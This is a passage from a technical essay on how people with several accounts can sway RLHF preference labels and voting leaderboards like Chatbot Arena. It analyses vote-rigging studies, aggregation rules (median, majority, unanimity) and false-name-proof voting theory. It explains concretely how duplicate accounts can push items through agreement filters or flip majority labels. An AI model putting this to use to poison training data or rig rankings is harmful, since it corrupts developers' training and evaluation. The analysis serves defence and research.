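A cap on accepted work also limits what a rater can earn, so even someone indifferent to the model may want a second account.

Let v be the pay for one comparison minus the value of the time it takes. A new account brings in c × v and costs a, so it is profitable when

v > a / c

The right-hand side is the same price that someone seeking influence would pay. A rater who earns $35 an hour, makes 12 comparisons an hour, and could earn $15 an hour elsewhere gains $20 an hour, or $1.67 per comparison. A $70 account is therefore worth buying under a cap of 60 comparisons, where the gain is $100, but not under a cap of 30, where it is $50.

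A tighter cap therefore makes each extra account less profitable, but it also stops a larger number of honest workers before they have earned as much as they want. Some of these workers can get a second account for much less than $70, for instance by borrowing a relative's, and a free account is profitable under any cap.

*PrivacyAlign* offered little reward for a second account. Tamber and colleagues paid £10 an hour, so if six samples took half an hour, another account would have brought in £5. They also accepted only people with at least 200 earlier submissions on Prolific and an approval rate of at least 99%, so anyone opening a new account would have had to build that record before earning the £5. These requirements were less of an obstacle to someone who already had two established accounts.

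Capping how many of a rater's comparisons are used in training creates no financial motive to open a second account, because the rater still gets paid for all of them. Only someone who wants more influence on the training gains from a second account. However, the developer pays for work it doesn't use. In the running example, it would pay the hundredth rater for 240 comparisons and use 60. A rate limit creates some financial motive, but less than a cap on the total work a rater can do, because a second account raises a worker's daily income even if one account could eventually do all the work.

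### Votes on a public leaderboard

Researchers have measured how many votes it takes to change a public leaderboard, which gives some idea of how account limits work in practice. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores.

A leaderboard differs from training data. It estimates one score for each model, and a small change in a score can alter the ranking if two models are close. Anyone can take part and write their own prompts, whereas annotators usually have to pass checks and work from prompts they are given. The two do overlap somewhat. Arena says in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that when it tests unreleased models, it shares conversation data with their developers to help them improve the models.

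In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to simulate an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard. They started with 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users and added votes from a simulated attacker trying to move one model up or down. The attacker recognized that model's answers 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to be one of the two models being compared. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 prompts.

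Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on how close its neighbors were. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, equal to only 0.19% of all votes in the dataset but 6.6% of the 47,703 votes the model had already received. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The model in 129th place needed 381 votes to reach 125th.

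These were simulations, and Chatbot Arena told the researchers it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking. But a small number of votes can affect a ranking even without an attacker. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a separate analysis in which removing less than 0.3% of the ratings changed the top model on most platforms.

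Huang and colleagues then estimated what an attack would cost. If the attacker needs N actions and each account can perform at most c, then

total cost = ⌈N/c⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + preparation

where ⌈N/c⌉ means N/c rounded up. Apart from the rounding, the first term charges the attacker the same a/c for each action as in the annotation example. The researchers put the preparation cost at no more than $440. With no limit on accounts and nothing to slow down each vote, the attacker needs only one account, and preparation accounts for nearly the whole cost. Chatbot Arena has always had some protection, such as bot detection, so this was never the real price.

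The number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on whether the cap counts votes or prompts. The attacker's model appeared in only a small fraction of the battles, so the 3,127 votes took about 206,000 prompts. With a cap of 100 per account, the attacker would need 32 accounts if the site counted only votes, but about 2,060 if it counted prompts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also promote a model by voting in battles where it doesn't appear. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two models can slightly change the score of a third. They simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and 129 models. In an idealized test, the attacker knew every model's name and tried to promote models that ranked 92nd on average. In 5,000 battles, an attacker who voted only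 when the chosen model appeared raised it by one place, while one who could vote in every battle raised it by five. The gains were five and ten places in 20,000 battles, and 13 and 22 places in 50,000.

According to the abstract, "hundreds" of votes can improve a ranking, which is roughly consistent with gaining five places from 5,000 votes. The two studies' vote counts are hard to compare because the first study concentrated on the top and bottom of the leaderboard and the second on the middle. But the second attack weakens the case for counting prompts. If nearly every prompt leads to a useful vote, an attacker limited to 100 actions per account needs about 200 accounts for 20,000 battles, whether the site counts prompts or votes.

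### Setting the limit from honest activity

Huang and colleagues propose basing the rate limit on how much honest people use the site. A simple choice is the median number of prompts per user in a period with no known attackers. The annotation example above supports this, since the best cap there was the number of comparisons that most raters made.

On a site with many casual visitors, however, the median can be very low. The votes in the simulation averaged 3.5 per user, and everyone in the dataset had voted at least once, so the median could not have been higher than five. With a limit of five votes per account, the attacker would need 626 accounts to cast 3,127 votes. But the site would also turn away its most active visitors or discard many of their votes. The proposal concerns activity over a period of time, so a lifetime total is only a rough guide to the limit.

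A tight limit can also make attackers harder to detect. Huang and colleagues tested ways of flagging users whose votes differ from other people's, and measured how many votes an attacker could cast before the test flagged them. An account with five votes provides very little data for such a test. Min and colleagues likewise note that attackers with several accounts weaken any check on individual users.

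They therefore tried a filter that ignores which account cast a vote and discards votes that seem unlikely. If past results give one model more than a 70% chance of winning and a voter chooses the other, the site drops the vote. This reduced the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. The filter also removes honest votes for the weaker model and would make it harder for a model to overcome a poor early record.

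Huang and colleagues consider login the most effective way to make accounts more expensive. If every account needs a phone number or a social media profile, an attacker has to obtain many of them, while an honest visitor already has one. But some people may use the site differently if they can't be anonymous, which would change the data. They also concede that a well-funded attacker could hire many people to vote. A cap on accounts won't stop these people if each has only one.

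### What the site has changed since

Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024, and the site has since strengthened its defenses. By May 2025, LMArena had the daily limit per IP address and an automated bot check on every chat and vote, and was planning an optional login. In July 2025, it improved its filter for prompts meant to make models reveal their identity. It also began giving more weight to less frequent battles, so the vote counts in the two studies may no longer apply.

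Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently, which barely changed the rankings. In March 2026, it limited voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Previously, other members of its Discord community could also vote.

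None of these changes caps each person's total votes. Arena invites visitors in its *FAQ* to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. The company's current policy no longer lists its safeguards, so it is unclear whether the daily limit still applies.

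## Averaging within raters or within items first

When several raters label the same item (a prompt with two responses), a developer can average each rater's labels first and then combine the raters, or average each item's labels first and then combine the items. Suppose Ana labels ten items and always chooses the short answer, while two other raters label only the first item and choose the long one. Averaging within raters first gives support for the short answer of 100% from Ana and 0% from each of the others, or 33% overall. Averaging within items first gives 33% on the first item and 100% on the other nine, or 93% overall.

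The order also determines how much an extra account changes the result. If Ana spreads her ten labels over ten accounts, ten of the twelve accounts favor the short answer, and the rater-first result rises from 33% to 83%. The item-first result stays at 93% because every item still has the same labels. To raise it, Ana has to vote more than once on the same item. If she adds two more accounts on the first item, she casts three of its five votes, and the short answer wins a majority on all ten items.

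### A separate fit for each account

The simplest rater-first method averages the accounts' choice rates. This again gives each account equal weight, however many labels it submits, so every extra account counts as another rater.

A developer can also fit a separate reward model to each account and average the scores. Sixty comparisons are far too few to train a language model, so researchers fit a smaller model. Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced each response in Community Alignment to 15 features and estimated how much each of 2,387 annotators valued each feature. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, or between four and five per feature. If that annotator split the same work over six accounts, each account would have less than one comparison per feature. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the same order with groups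 instead of raters. Each group computes its own rewards, and then a central server combines them.

Averaging scores gives different results from averaging choice rates, because scores also measure how consistent a rater is. The hundredth rater in the running example chooses the short answer 60 times out of 60, so the best-fitting score difference is infinite. A common correction adds half a choice to each side, which gives log(60.5/0.5), or 4.8. If the other 99 raters' score differences average zero, this account moves the mean by 0.05, compared with 0.02 under the equal-weight loss. If the rater splits the 60 comparisons evenly across ten accounts, each account's score difference is 2.6 and together they move the mean by 0.24, compared with 0.18 under the equal-weight loss. With sixty accounts of one comparison each, the correction reduces each score difference to 1.1, and the mean moves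 by 0.41, compared with 0.79 under the equal-weight loss.

Averaging scores also rewards exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two labelers and two features. Response A has a value of 1/2 on both features, and response B has 3/4 on the first and zero on the second. One labeler cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. With their true weights averaged, A scores 1/2 and B scores 3/8, so the model gives A, which is worth 1/2 to the first labeler. If that labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's score drops to 1/4 while B's stays at 3/8. The model then gives B, which is worth 3/4 to them.

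In the paper's worst case, one labeler overrules everyone else by falsely claiming an intense preference about a feature that nobody cares about. This works because the others' preferences are weak, and the false claim is as strong as all of them combined.

### Replacing the mean with a median

A median is much harder than a mean to move by exaggerating. If three labelers' weights on a feature are −1, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is 0.2. It stays at 0.2 if the third labeler reports 100 instead of 0.5, while the mean rises from −0.1 to 33.

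Kleine Buening and colleagues build their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on this property. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeler's observed choices most probable.) They assume that every labeler's score for a response is a weighted sum of d known features. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the MLE of each labeler's weights from that labeler's own comparisons.
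2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, large enough that it very probably contains the true weights. Its size shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median separately for each feature. Repeat for every possible combination of picks, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the possible median that makes it look worst.
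5. Choose the model with the best worst-case score.

With a single feature, such as length, the possible medians form an interval. The method chooses the longest answers available if the whole interval is above zero, and the shortest if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval includes zero, the method favors neither.

The guarantees also assume that the average feature values a model can achieve form a box, meaning the developer can set each feature to any level in its range without affecting the others. The best model then pushes every feature to one end of its range. The sign of the median weight determines which end, so the labelers in effect hold a majority vote on each feature.

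This explains why lying doesn't help. Suppose for a moment that the method knows everyone's reported weights exactly. A labeler who wants short answers already gets them if the median weight on length is negative. If the median is positive, the labeler's own weight is already on the other side of it, and a more extreme number won't move it. The method is then exactly strategyproof. With estimated weights, small errors can shift the median in ways that a labeler might exploit, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains no more from misreporting than

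constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The factor κᵢ is larger when the labeler's comparisons say little about some of the features that a model could produce. A labeler can't change κᵢ by answering differently, because it depends only on which responses the developer showed them.

### How good is the resulting model?

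Kleine Buening and colleagues measure a model by labelers' average welfare. If everyone reports truthfully, their method falls short of the best possible model by at most

constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The first term accounts for the difference between a median and a mean, and the second accounts for errors in the estimated weights. κ* measures how well the labelers' comparisons cover the features of the best model. The bound shrinks toward zero as the number of labelers grows, provided the number of comparisons per labeler grows much faster.

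The second term of the bound falls to 1 only when each labeler has made about 226,000 comparisons, assuming 15 features, 100 labelers and δ = 0.05, and leaving out κ* and the constants. The method may do much better than its bound, but the bound gives no guarantee for a dataset with 60 comparisons per labeler.

For the first term, the proof assumes that labelers' weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and concludes that their median and mean converge. That is true of a symmetric population but not of a skewed one. If 70% of labelers have a weight of 1 on some feature and 30% have a weight of −4, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.5, however many labelers there are. The median method would then promote a feature that lowers average welfare.

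Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without the box assumption, an exactly strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of labelers. With 100 labelers, that is 1%.

The proof treats RLHF as an election among many possible responses to one prompt. Each of k labelers values their favorite at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost nothing. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that can elect three or more candidates must always follow the same voter. That voter's favorite may be worth almost nothing to anyone else, while their second choice is everyone else's favorite. Choosing the voter's favorite then yields a total welfare of about 1, while choosing their second choice would yield about k. Randomized rules do no better. If every labeler has a different favorite but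 they all share a second choice, a lottery among labelers almost never picks that second choice, which nearly everyone would have been happy with.

This is a worst case, and real preferences may be less extreme. The lottery among labelers that Wojtowicz and colleagues likened to pooled RLHF is strategyproof when labels contain no random error. They proved that it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a small group feels strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. That pattern did not arise in their four datasets, where the lottery lost only a limited part of the welfare. The datasets covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and Community Alignment. They also found that some Community Alignment annotators would be worse off under each of the lottery, ordinary RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare than under a model that picked responses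 at random.

The k-times theorem doesn't apply to the median method because the box assumption rules out elections of this kind. But real features often conflict. For example, a developer can't keep making answers both shorter and more thorough.

### A median still counts heads

All of these guarantees treat each labeler as one person. The definition of strategyproofness compares a labeler's true report with a false one while the list of labelers stays the same. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (Nehama, Todo and Yokoo, 2018) suggests that voting theorists long paid less attention to extra ballots than to insincere ones because a central authority can enforce one vote per person in most elections. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the labelers represent the population, an assumption that false accounts undermine too.

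Suppose 99 honest raters each have a score difference between the short and long answers. The median is the 50th value, counting from the lowest. If ten false accounts all report a very high value, the median becomes the 55th of 109 values. Each pair of false accounts moves the median up by one honest rater.

In the next table, the 99 honest values follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

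| False accounts | Position of the median among honest values | Median | Mean if false accounts report 5 | Mean if they report 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Between 50th and 51st | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 55th | 0.13 | 0.46 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 75th | 0.67 | 1.68 | 33.6 |
| 98 | 99th | 2.33 | 2.49 | 49.7 |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the false reports are, which is a large improvement over the mean. But it still shifts as the person adds accounts, and with 98 accounts they can push it to the highest honest value.

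The median does well in this table because most honest raters are near the middle. It can move much further when raters are polarized. If 50 raters have a score difference of −1 and 49 have a score difference of 1, the median is −1. Adding two false accounts to the smaller side changes the median to 1, while the mean moves only from −0.01 to 0.01.

Accounts with very little data can also do damage under the pessimistic version, because their confidence sets are so wide that their true values could be almost anywhere. If ten such accounts join 99 honest raters whose values the developer knows exactly, the lowest possible median is the 45th honest value and the highest is the 55th. When zero lies between those two, the method no longer favors either answer. A person can therefore block a narrow majority without supplying enough comparisons to establish a preference. Splitting one account into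 several also weakens the limit on lying. For six accounts with ten comparisons each, the bound is about 2.4 times as loose as for one account with 60, and it doesn't cover accounts that lie together.

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which a planner chooses where on a line to build a facility. In *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (Yan and Chen, 2020), each person can have several locations, such as the homes in a community they represent. People can misstate their locations, hide some, or report the same one repeatedly. If the planner knows which reports come from the same person, taking each person's median and then the median of those stops them from gaining by doing any of these. If the planner doesn't know, the only strategyproof rules are those that build in the same place whatever anyone reports. Similarly, averaging within raters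 first stops a person from gaining by repeating a judgment within one account, but preventing the same gain across several accounts requires knowing who owns them.

### Several labels on one item

Item-first averaging needs more than one label per item, which multiplies the cost of annotation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset for which Nvidia's researchers asked Scale AI to send each pair of responses to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Annotators chose from six options, ranging from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no ties allowed. They could also declare both responses invalid.

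For each item, the researchers kept the three labels that were most alike, averaged them, and rounded to the nearest whole number. They discarded the 10% of items whose three closest labels spanned more than two points, such as an item labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. They also excluded the 22% of items whose average rounded to zero, such as one with the labels −1, −1 and 1. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

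The raw labels scored 0.49 on weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping items with a wide spread raised the score to 0.84, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.88. Some of that increase must come from removing careless answers, but this filtering would raise the score even if every disagreement were sincere.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied almost the same procedure to more than 40,000 items, with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators averaged roughly 19 to 32 labels each on the items that were kept.

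Averaging the labels on each item does not by itself change any rater's influence. If every item has three labels and the developer trains on their average, the objective is the same as the pooled loss, so splitting a rater's work among several accounts changes nothing. The selection and rounding steps give extra accounts a new use.

Suppose three honest annotators give an item −2, −1 and 1. The Nvidia rules would remove the item because its labels span three points. If one person then adds a 3 from each of two accounts, the three closest labels are 1, 3 and 3, and the item enters the dataset with a label of 2. The filter uses agreement as a sign of reliability, but one person can make two accounts agree perfectly. If the honest annotators had agreed with each other, the filter would have kept their labels instead.

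A single account can also delete items. If two honest annotators both favor the second response and a third account answers −1, the item always drops out, either because its average rounds to zero or because the spread is too wide. *HelpSteer3-Preference* removed any item that even one annotator marked as having no valid response. Someone who used that option on every item where they expected to lose could remove those items from the training data, though many such answers would be easy to notice.

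### Majority labels and the Condorcet winner

A simpler item-first method gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose. One reason to do this comes from voting theory. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

Standard reward modeling doesn't always rank the Condorcet winner first. Suppose 51 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by 51 to 49. But B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so it has the best average record, and a reward model trained on all the labels ranks it first.

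*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on majority labels fixes this. Each pair of responses contributes one comparison, won by whichever response the majority prefers. The reward model then ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none.

The Copeland rule ignores the size of a majority, so a few accounts can have a drastic effect when the vote is close. If one of the 49 opens three more accounts, A loses both of its contests by 51 to 52. B now has two wins and C has one, and A drops from first place to last. Under standard training, A's average support would have fallen only from 51% to 49.5%.

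The theorem assumes that every rater judges every pair. With three to five labels per item, the majority in the sample often differs from the majority of all raters. If 60% of raters prefer the short answer, it wins 65% of three-label votes and 68% of five-label votes, so small panels exaggerate the majority's lead, but the minority still wins some votes.

A panel's verdict also depends on who is in the pool of available annotators, and false accounts change that pool. When Ghafouri and colleagues drew panels of five annotators, limiting the pool to the more consistent half reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 17 prompts, and limiting it to the less consistent half reversed it for 11.

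Xiao and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF is Condorcet consistent if exactly one labeler judges each pair, which they consider the usual practice. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person, so the reward model ranks first whichever response won all of its recorded comparisons, which may not be the one most people prefer.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that standard training gives less weight to people with strong preferences, because their choices are more predictable. It also shows that if people's differences from the average are symmetric, the majority always favors the response with the higher average value. This condition excludes cases where most people mildly favor a response and a minority strongly opposes it. The paper's method trains a reward model to agree with as many labels as possible, regardless of the margin, and needs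 neither rater identities nor several labels per item. In simulations with artificial raters modeled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

Per-item voting also discourages lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, deciding each query by a vote is strategyproof as long as additional support never hurts a response. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because each query has only two responses. As with the median, though, the proof assumes a fixed set of voters.

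### How often one person holds the majority

Suppose a platform has 100 accounts and draws three of them at random to label each item. A person with one account can never hold a majority of the three votes. With a accounts out of N, the chance of holding at least two is approximately

3 × a × (a − 1) / N²

which grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. Five accounts give a person control of 0.6% of items and ten give them 2.6%, more than four times as much.

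A person with only one of the three votes can still decide the label when the other two raters disagree. The last column of the table includes those cases, assuming the other raters are evenly divided.

| Accounts held, out of 100 | Holds a majority of three labels | Holds a majority of five labels | Decides the result of three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 7.5% |
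| 10 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 10.1% | 5.3% | 29.6% |

On contested items, a person's influence grows almost in proportion to their number of accounts, and most of it comes from tie-breaking votes. When everyone else agrees, a person can change an item's label only by casting a majority of its votes. If all the honest raters prefer the long answer, a person with one account can't reverse any labels, but a person with ten can reverse 2.6% of them. Collecting five labels per item instead of three cuts this to 0.7% but costs two thirds more.

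These figures are for accounts that each do the same amount of work, so a person with ten accounts does ten times as much as an ordinary rater. A rater who splits a fixed amount of work across several accounts gains far less. In the running example, 6,000 labels would cover 2,000 items with three labels each, and the hundredth rater would supply 60 of them. If that rater splits the 60 labels across six accounts and the platform assigns items at random, fewer than one item on average will be labeled by two of those accounts.

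If the platform lets raters choose their items, the person can do better by labeling the same 30 items from two accounts than by labeling 60 items once. There is no gain when the other raters are evenly divided, because the person decides about 30 labels either way. If 80% of the others prefer the long answer, single votes on 60 items decide about 19 labels, while double votes on 30 items still decide all 30. If the others all prefer the long answer, single votes decide no labels. Random assignment would remove most of this advantage, but it would not stop someone willing to do a full rater's work under every account.

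## What a false-name-proof rule gives up

Split-neutral weighting stops a person from gaining influence by dividing a fixed amount of work among accounts, but the person can still gain by doing more work under more names. A false-name-proof rule has to prevent both. Researchers have worked out which voting rules do this. For a choice between two responses, the best of these rules picks the response that every rater prefers and, if raters disagree, picks one of the two with equal probability.

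### Participation, neutrality and anonymity

False-name-proofness is easy to achieve on its own. A developer who ignores the votes and picks a response at random gives nobody a reason to vote twice, or even once. It is harder to find a rule that also responds to the votes. Theorists usually look for one with three other properties:

- Participation: nobody ever gets a better result by staying away than by casting an honest vote.
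- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike, so if every voter swapped two options on their ballot, those options would swap their chances of winning.
- Anonymity: the result depends on the ballots and not on who cast them, so two voters could exchange ballots without changing it.

Majority rule has all three properties when there are two options, but it isn't false-name-proof, because a second account can break a tie.

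### Why a second vote can't count

Suppose a people vote for the short answer and b people vote for the long one, and let P(a, b) be the probability that the short answer wins. Participation means that one more vote for the short answer never lowers P, since otherwise the person casting it would do better to stay away. False-name-proofness means that, once somebody has voted for the short answer, one more vote for it never raises P, since that person could cast it from a second account. A number that can neither fall nor rise stays the same, so

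P(a + 1, b) = P(a, b) whenever a is at least 1

The same holds for the long answer. The rule can therefore respond only to whether each side has any votes, not how many. If both sides have votes, neutrality requires a 50% chance for each. If only one side has votes, the rule can choose it with certainty.

Under the unanimity rule, an option wins if every vote favors it, and otherwise a coin flip decides. Nobody gains from a second vote under this rule. If everyone else agrees with you, your option wins with your first vote. If the others disagree among themselves, the coin decides regardless of how you vote. If they all oppose you, your first vote forces a coin flip, and a second vote doesn't change that.

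*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) characterizes all neutral and anonymous voting rules that satisfy participation and are false-name-proof, for any number of options. Each rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

Even with the fixed probability set to zero, these rules respond very little to raters' preferences when there are many options. A response that every rater ranks first can win only if the draw includes it. With n responses, the probability of that is 2/n, which is one half for four responses and one fifth for ten.

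One reason for this bluntness is that the conditions also remove any gain from lying, as Fioravanti and Massó (2023) prove in *False-name-proof and Strategy-proof Voting Rules under Separable Preferences*. Suppose a person can cast an honest ballot, a dishonest one, or both. Casting only the honest ballot is at least as good as casting both, because an extra ballot never helps. Casting both is at least as good as casting only the dishonest ballot, because adding an honest ballot never hurts. Casting only the honest ballot is therefore at least as good as casting only the dishonest one.

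Few rules for three or more options have that property. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, give two examples. The first draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. The second draws one voter at random and chooses that voter's favorite, and Wojtowicz and colleagues compared pooled RLHF to this lottery. Neither rule is false-name-proof, since someone with extra accounts can win the majority vote in the first and is more likely to be drawn in the second. Replacing the majority vote in the first with the unanimity rule gives Conitzer's rule.

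### A weaker condition and another impossibility

Conitzer's definition of false-name-proofness covers any extra ballots, including ones that differ from the person's first. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, require only that a person can't gain from identical copies. They have in mind someone who keeps reloading a web page and clicking the same option. They also consider only deterministic rules, which never use chance.

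Even so, they prove that no such rule is neutral and satisfies participation if voters may rank the options in any order. They first show that adding a copy of a ballot doesn't change the result. The original voter can't prefer the result with the copy, or that voter would gain by voting again under a false name. If a separate person with the same preferences cast the copy, that person couldn't prefer the result without it, or they would do better by not voting. Because the two voters have the same preferences, with no ties, the two results must be identical.

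It follows that a voter could add a copy of their ballot under a new name and then withdraw the original, without either step changing the result. The rule is therefore anonymous, meaning that names don't matter, even though nobody required it to be.

With two options, the contradiction then takes only two voters, one who prefers A and one who prefers B. If both switch sides, neutrality requires the winner to change, but anonymity rules this out because there is still one ballot for each option. A deterministic rule has to break this tie, which means favoring one option.

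The weaker condition leaves more freedom when ballots are rankings of many responses. Bonifacio and Fioravanti point out that any rule passes if it depends only on which ballots appear, not on how many times each one appears. For instance, a developer could count every distinct ranking once. But ten people who submit the same ranking would then count as one, while a person with two accounts could count as two by swapping a pair of responses near the bottom of one ranking. With only two responses, there are two possible ballots, so the extra freedom disappears.

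### Rules with a default

A developer who gives up neutrality can replace the coin flip with a default outcome and depart from it only if everyone agrees. Two of the best-known results in this area lead to rules like this, each for a restricted set of preferences.

The first concerns choosing a set of items. Suppose each rater lists the features they want in an answer, such as sources, headings or a summary. Their preferences are separable if adding a feature they like always improves the answer and adding one they dislike always worsens it, whatever else the answer contains. For such preferences, Fioravanti and Massó study rules that are false-name-proof, reward honesty and can produce any combination of features. They prove that, for each feature, any such rule must require either a single vote or everyone's vote to include it.

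Each rater can therefore impose or veto a feature, depending on the developer's threshold. If 5% of people want headings and the developer asks 100 of them, a one-vote threshold adds headings 99.4% of the time. If 95% want headings, a unanimous threshold adds them only 0.6% of the time.

Some annotation projects already use a one-vote threshold for particular decisions. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, let any one annotator remove an item. Under this rule, a second account gives a person no more power over items their first account has already labeled, but it can let them remove items the first account never saw.

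The other result concerns options on a line, such as answer lengths, when voters have single-peaked preferences. This means each voter has a favorite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. If the developer chooses the median of the reported favorites, voters can't gain by lying, but they can still gain by adding accounts. Fioravanti and Massó describe a solution that Todo and colleagues found in 2011. With n voters, the developer adds n − 1 fixed ballots at a default point and takes the median of all 2n − 1 ballots.

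Suppose the default is 200 words and three raters want 250, 300 and 400. The developer adds two ballots at 200, so the median is 250. If the rater who wants 400 opens more accounts, the developer adds more ballots at 200, and the median stays at 250. The answer length moves away from the default only if all the raters want to move it in the same direction, and then only as far as the rater who wants the smallest change. If even one rater prefers 150 words, the length stays at 200.

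Todo and colleagues showed that no other anonymous and efficient rule resists extra ballots on a line. (A rule is efficient if it never picks an outcome when another would suit someone better and no one worse.) *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) notes that later research identified the networks on which such rules exist.

### Do real preferences fit?

Real-world rankings rarely satisfy these restrictions. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), the widely used PrefLib library contained no single-peaked set of complete rankings. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) checked 25 of the library's files, including figure skating results, students' course preferences and people's favorite sushi, and found that none were single-peaked on a line.

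Raters comparing chatbot answers have at least as many things to disagree about. If preferences are single-peaked, majorities can't form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such cycles arise under mild conditions if each rater ranks the responses according to the Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. This result is about a model of raters, not data from real ones, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't count on single-peaked data.

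One unusual ranking or careless click is enough to rule out an exact fit. The survey raises the possibility that real data are nearly single-peaked. A near fit would not make the default rule on a line any less blunt, but it would be good enough for that rule, because anyone whose own preferences are single-peaked gains nothing from extra accounts, whatever the others report.

It is hard to check whether preferences are separable using ordinary comparisons, because two responses usually differ in many features. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model adds up the values of an answer's features, so it assumes separability without testing it. A likely exception is a rater who wants either a worked example or a long explanation, but finds an answer with both tedious. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if even one preference of this sort is allowed, some rule that worked before no longer works, because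 a person with that preference may do better by not voting.

Conitzer and Yokoo doubt that restricting preferences can help much, because the result is already bad with two options. Every possible preference over two responses is single-peaked, so assuming single-peaked preferences rules out none of them.

### Unanimous labels

To apply the unanimity rule, a developer could send each pair of responses to several raters, accept their label if they all agree, and flip a coin if they don't. Suppose each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time. With five raters, all of them are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and all are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. They disagree the other 83% of the time, and the coin is right in half of those cases. The label is therefore right 58% of the time, compared with 84% under majority vote and 70% with a single rater.

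| Raters per item | How often they all agree | Right under the unanimity rule | Right under majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 37% | 66% | 78% |
| 5 | 17% | 58% | 84% |
| 9 | 4% | 52% | 90% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 50% | 95% |

Adding raters normally improves a label, but under the unanimity rule it makes the label worse, because each extra rater is another chance of disagreement. The size of the majority also has no effect. If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen, just as it would after a vote of 51 to 50.

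Real annotators agree more often than independent raters would in this example, but they still disagree on most items. For *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators gave each comparison of language models one of four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of the samples. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), all five experts judging the look of images gave the same verdict, which could be a tie, on 42% of pairs.

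The MultiPref dataset has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts on each of 10,461 comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that both pairs were internally unanimous on 27.6% of the comparisons, and that the crowdworkers' label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of those. All four therefore agreed on about 21% of the dataset. Even if every one of those labels were right, flipping a coin for the rest would give the correct label on only about 61% of the comparisons.

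Jha also found that a unanimous label can be wrong. On 9.2% of the items where each pair was unanimous, the crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners. A developer who had hired only one pair would have seen perfect agreement on those items.

### Dropping items and adding them up

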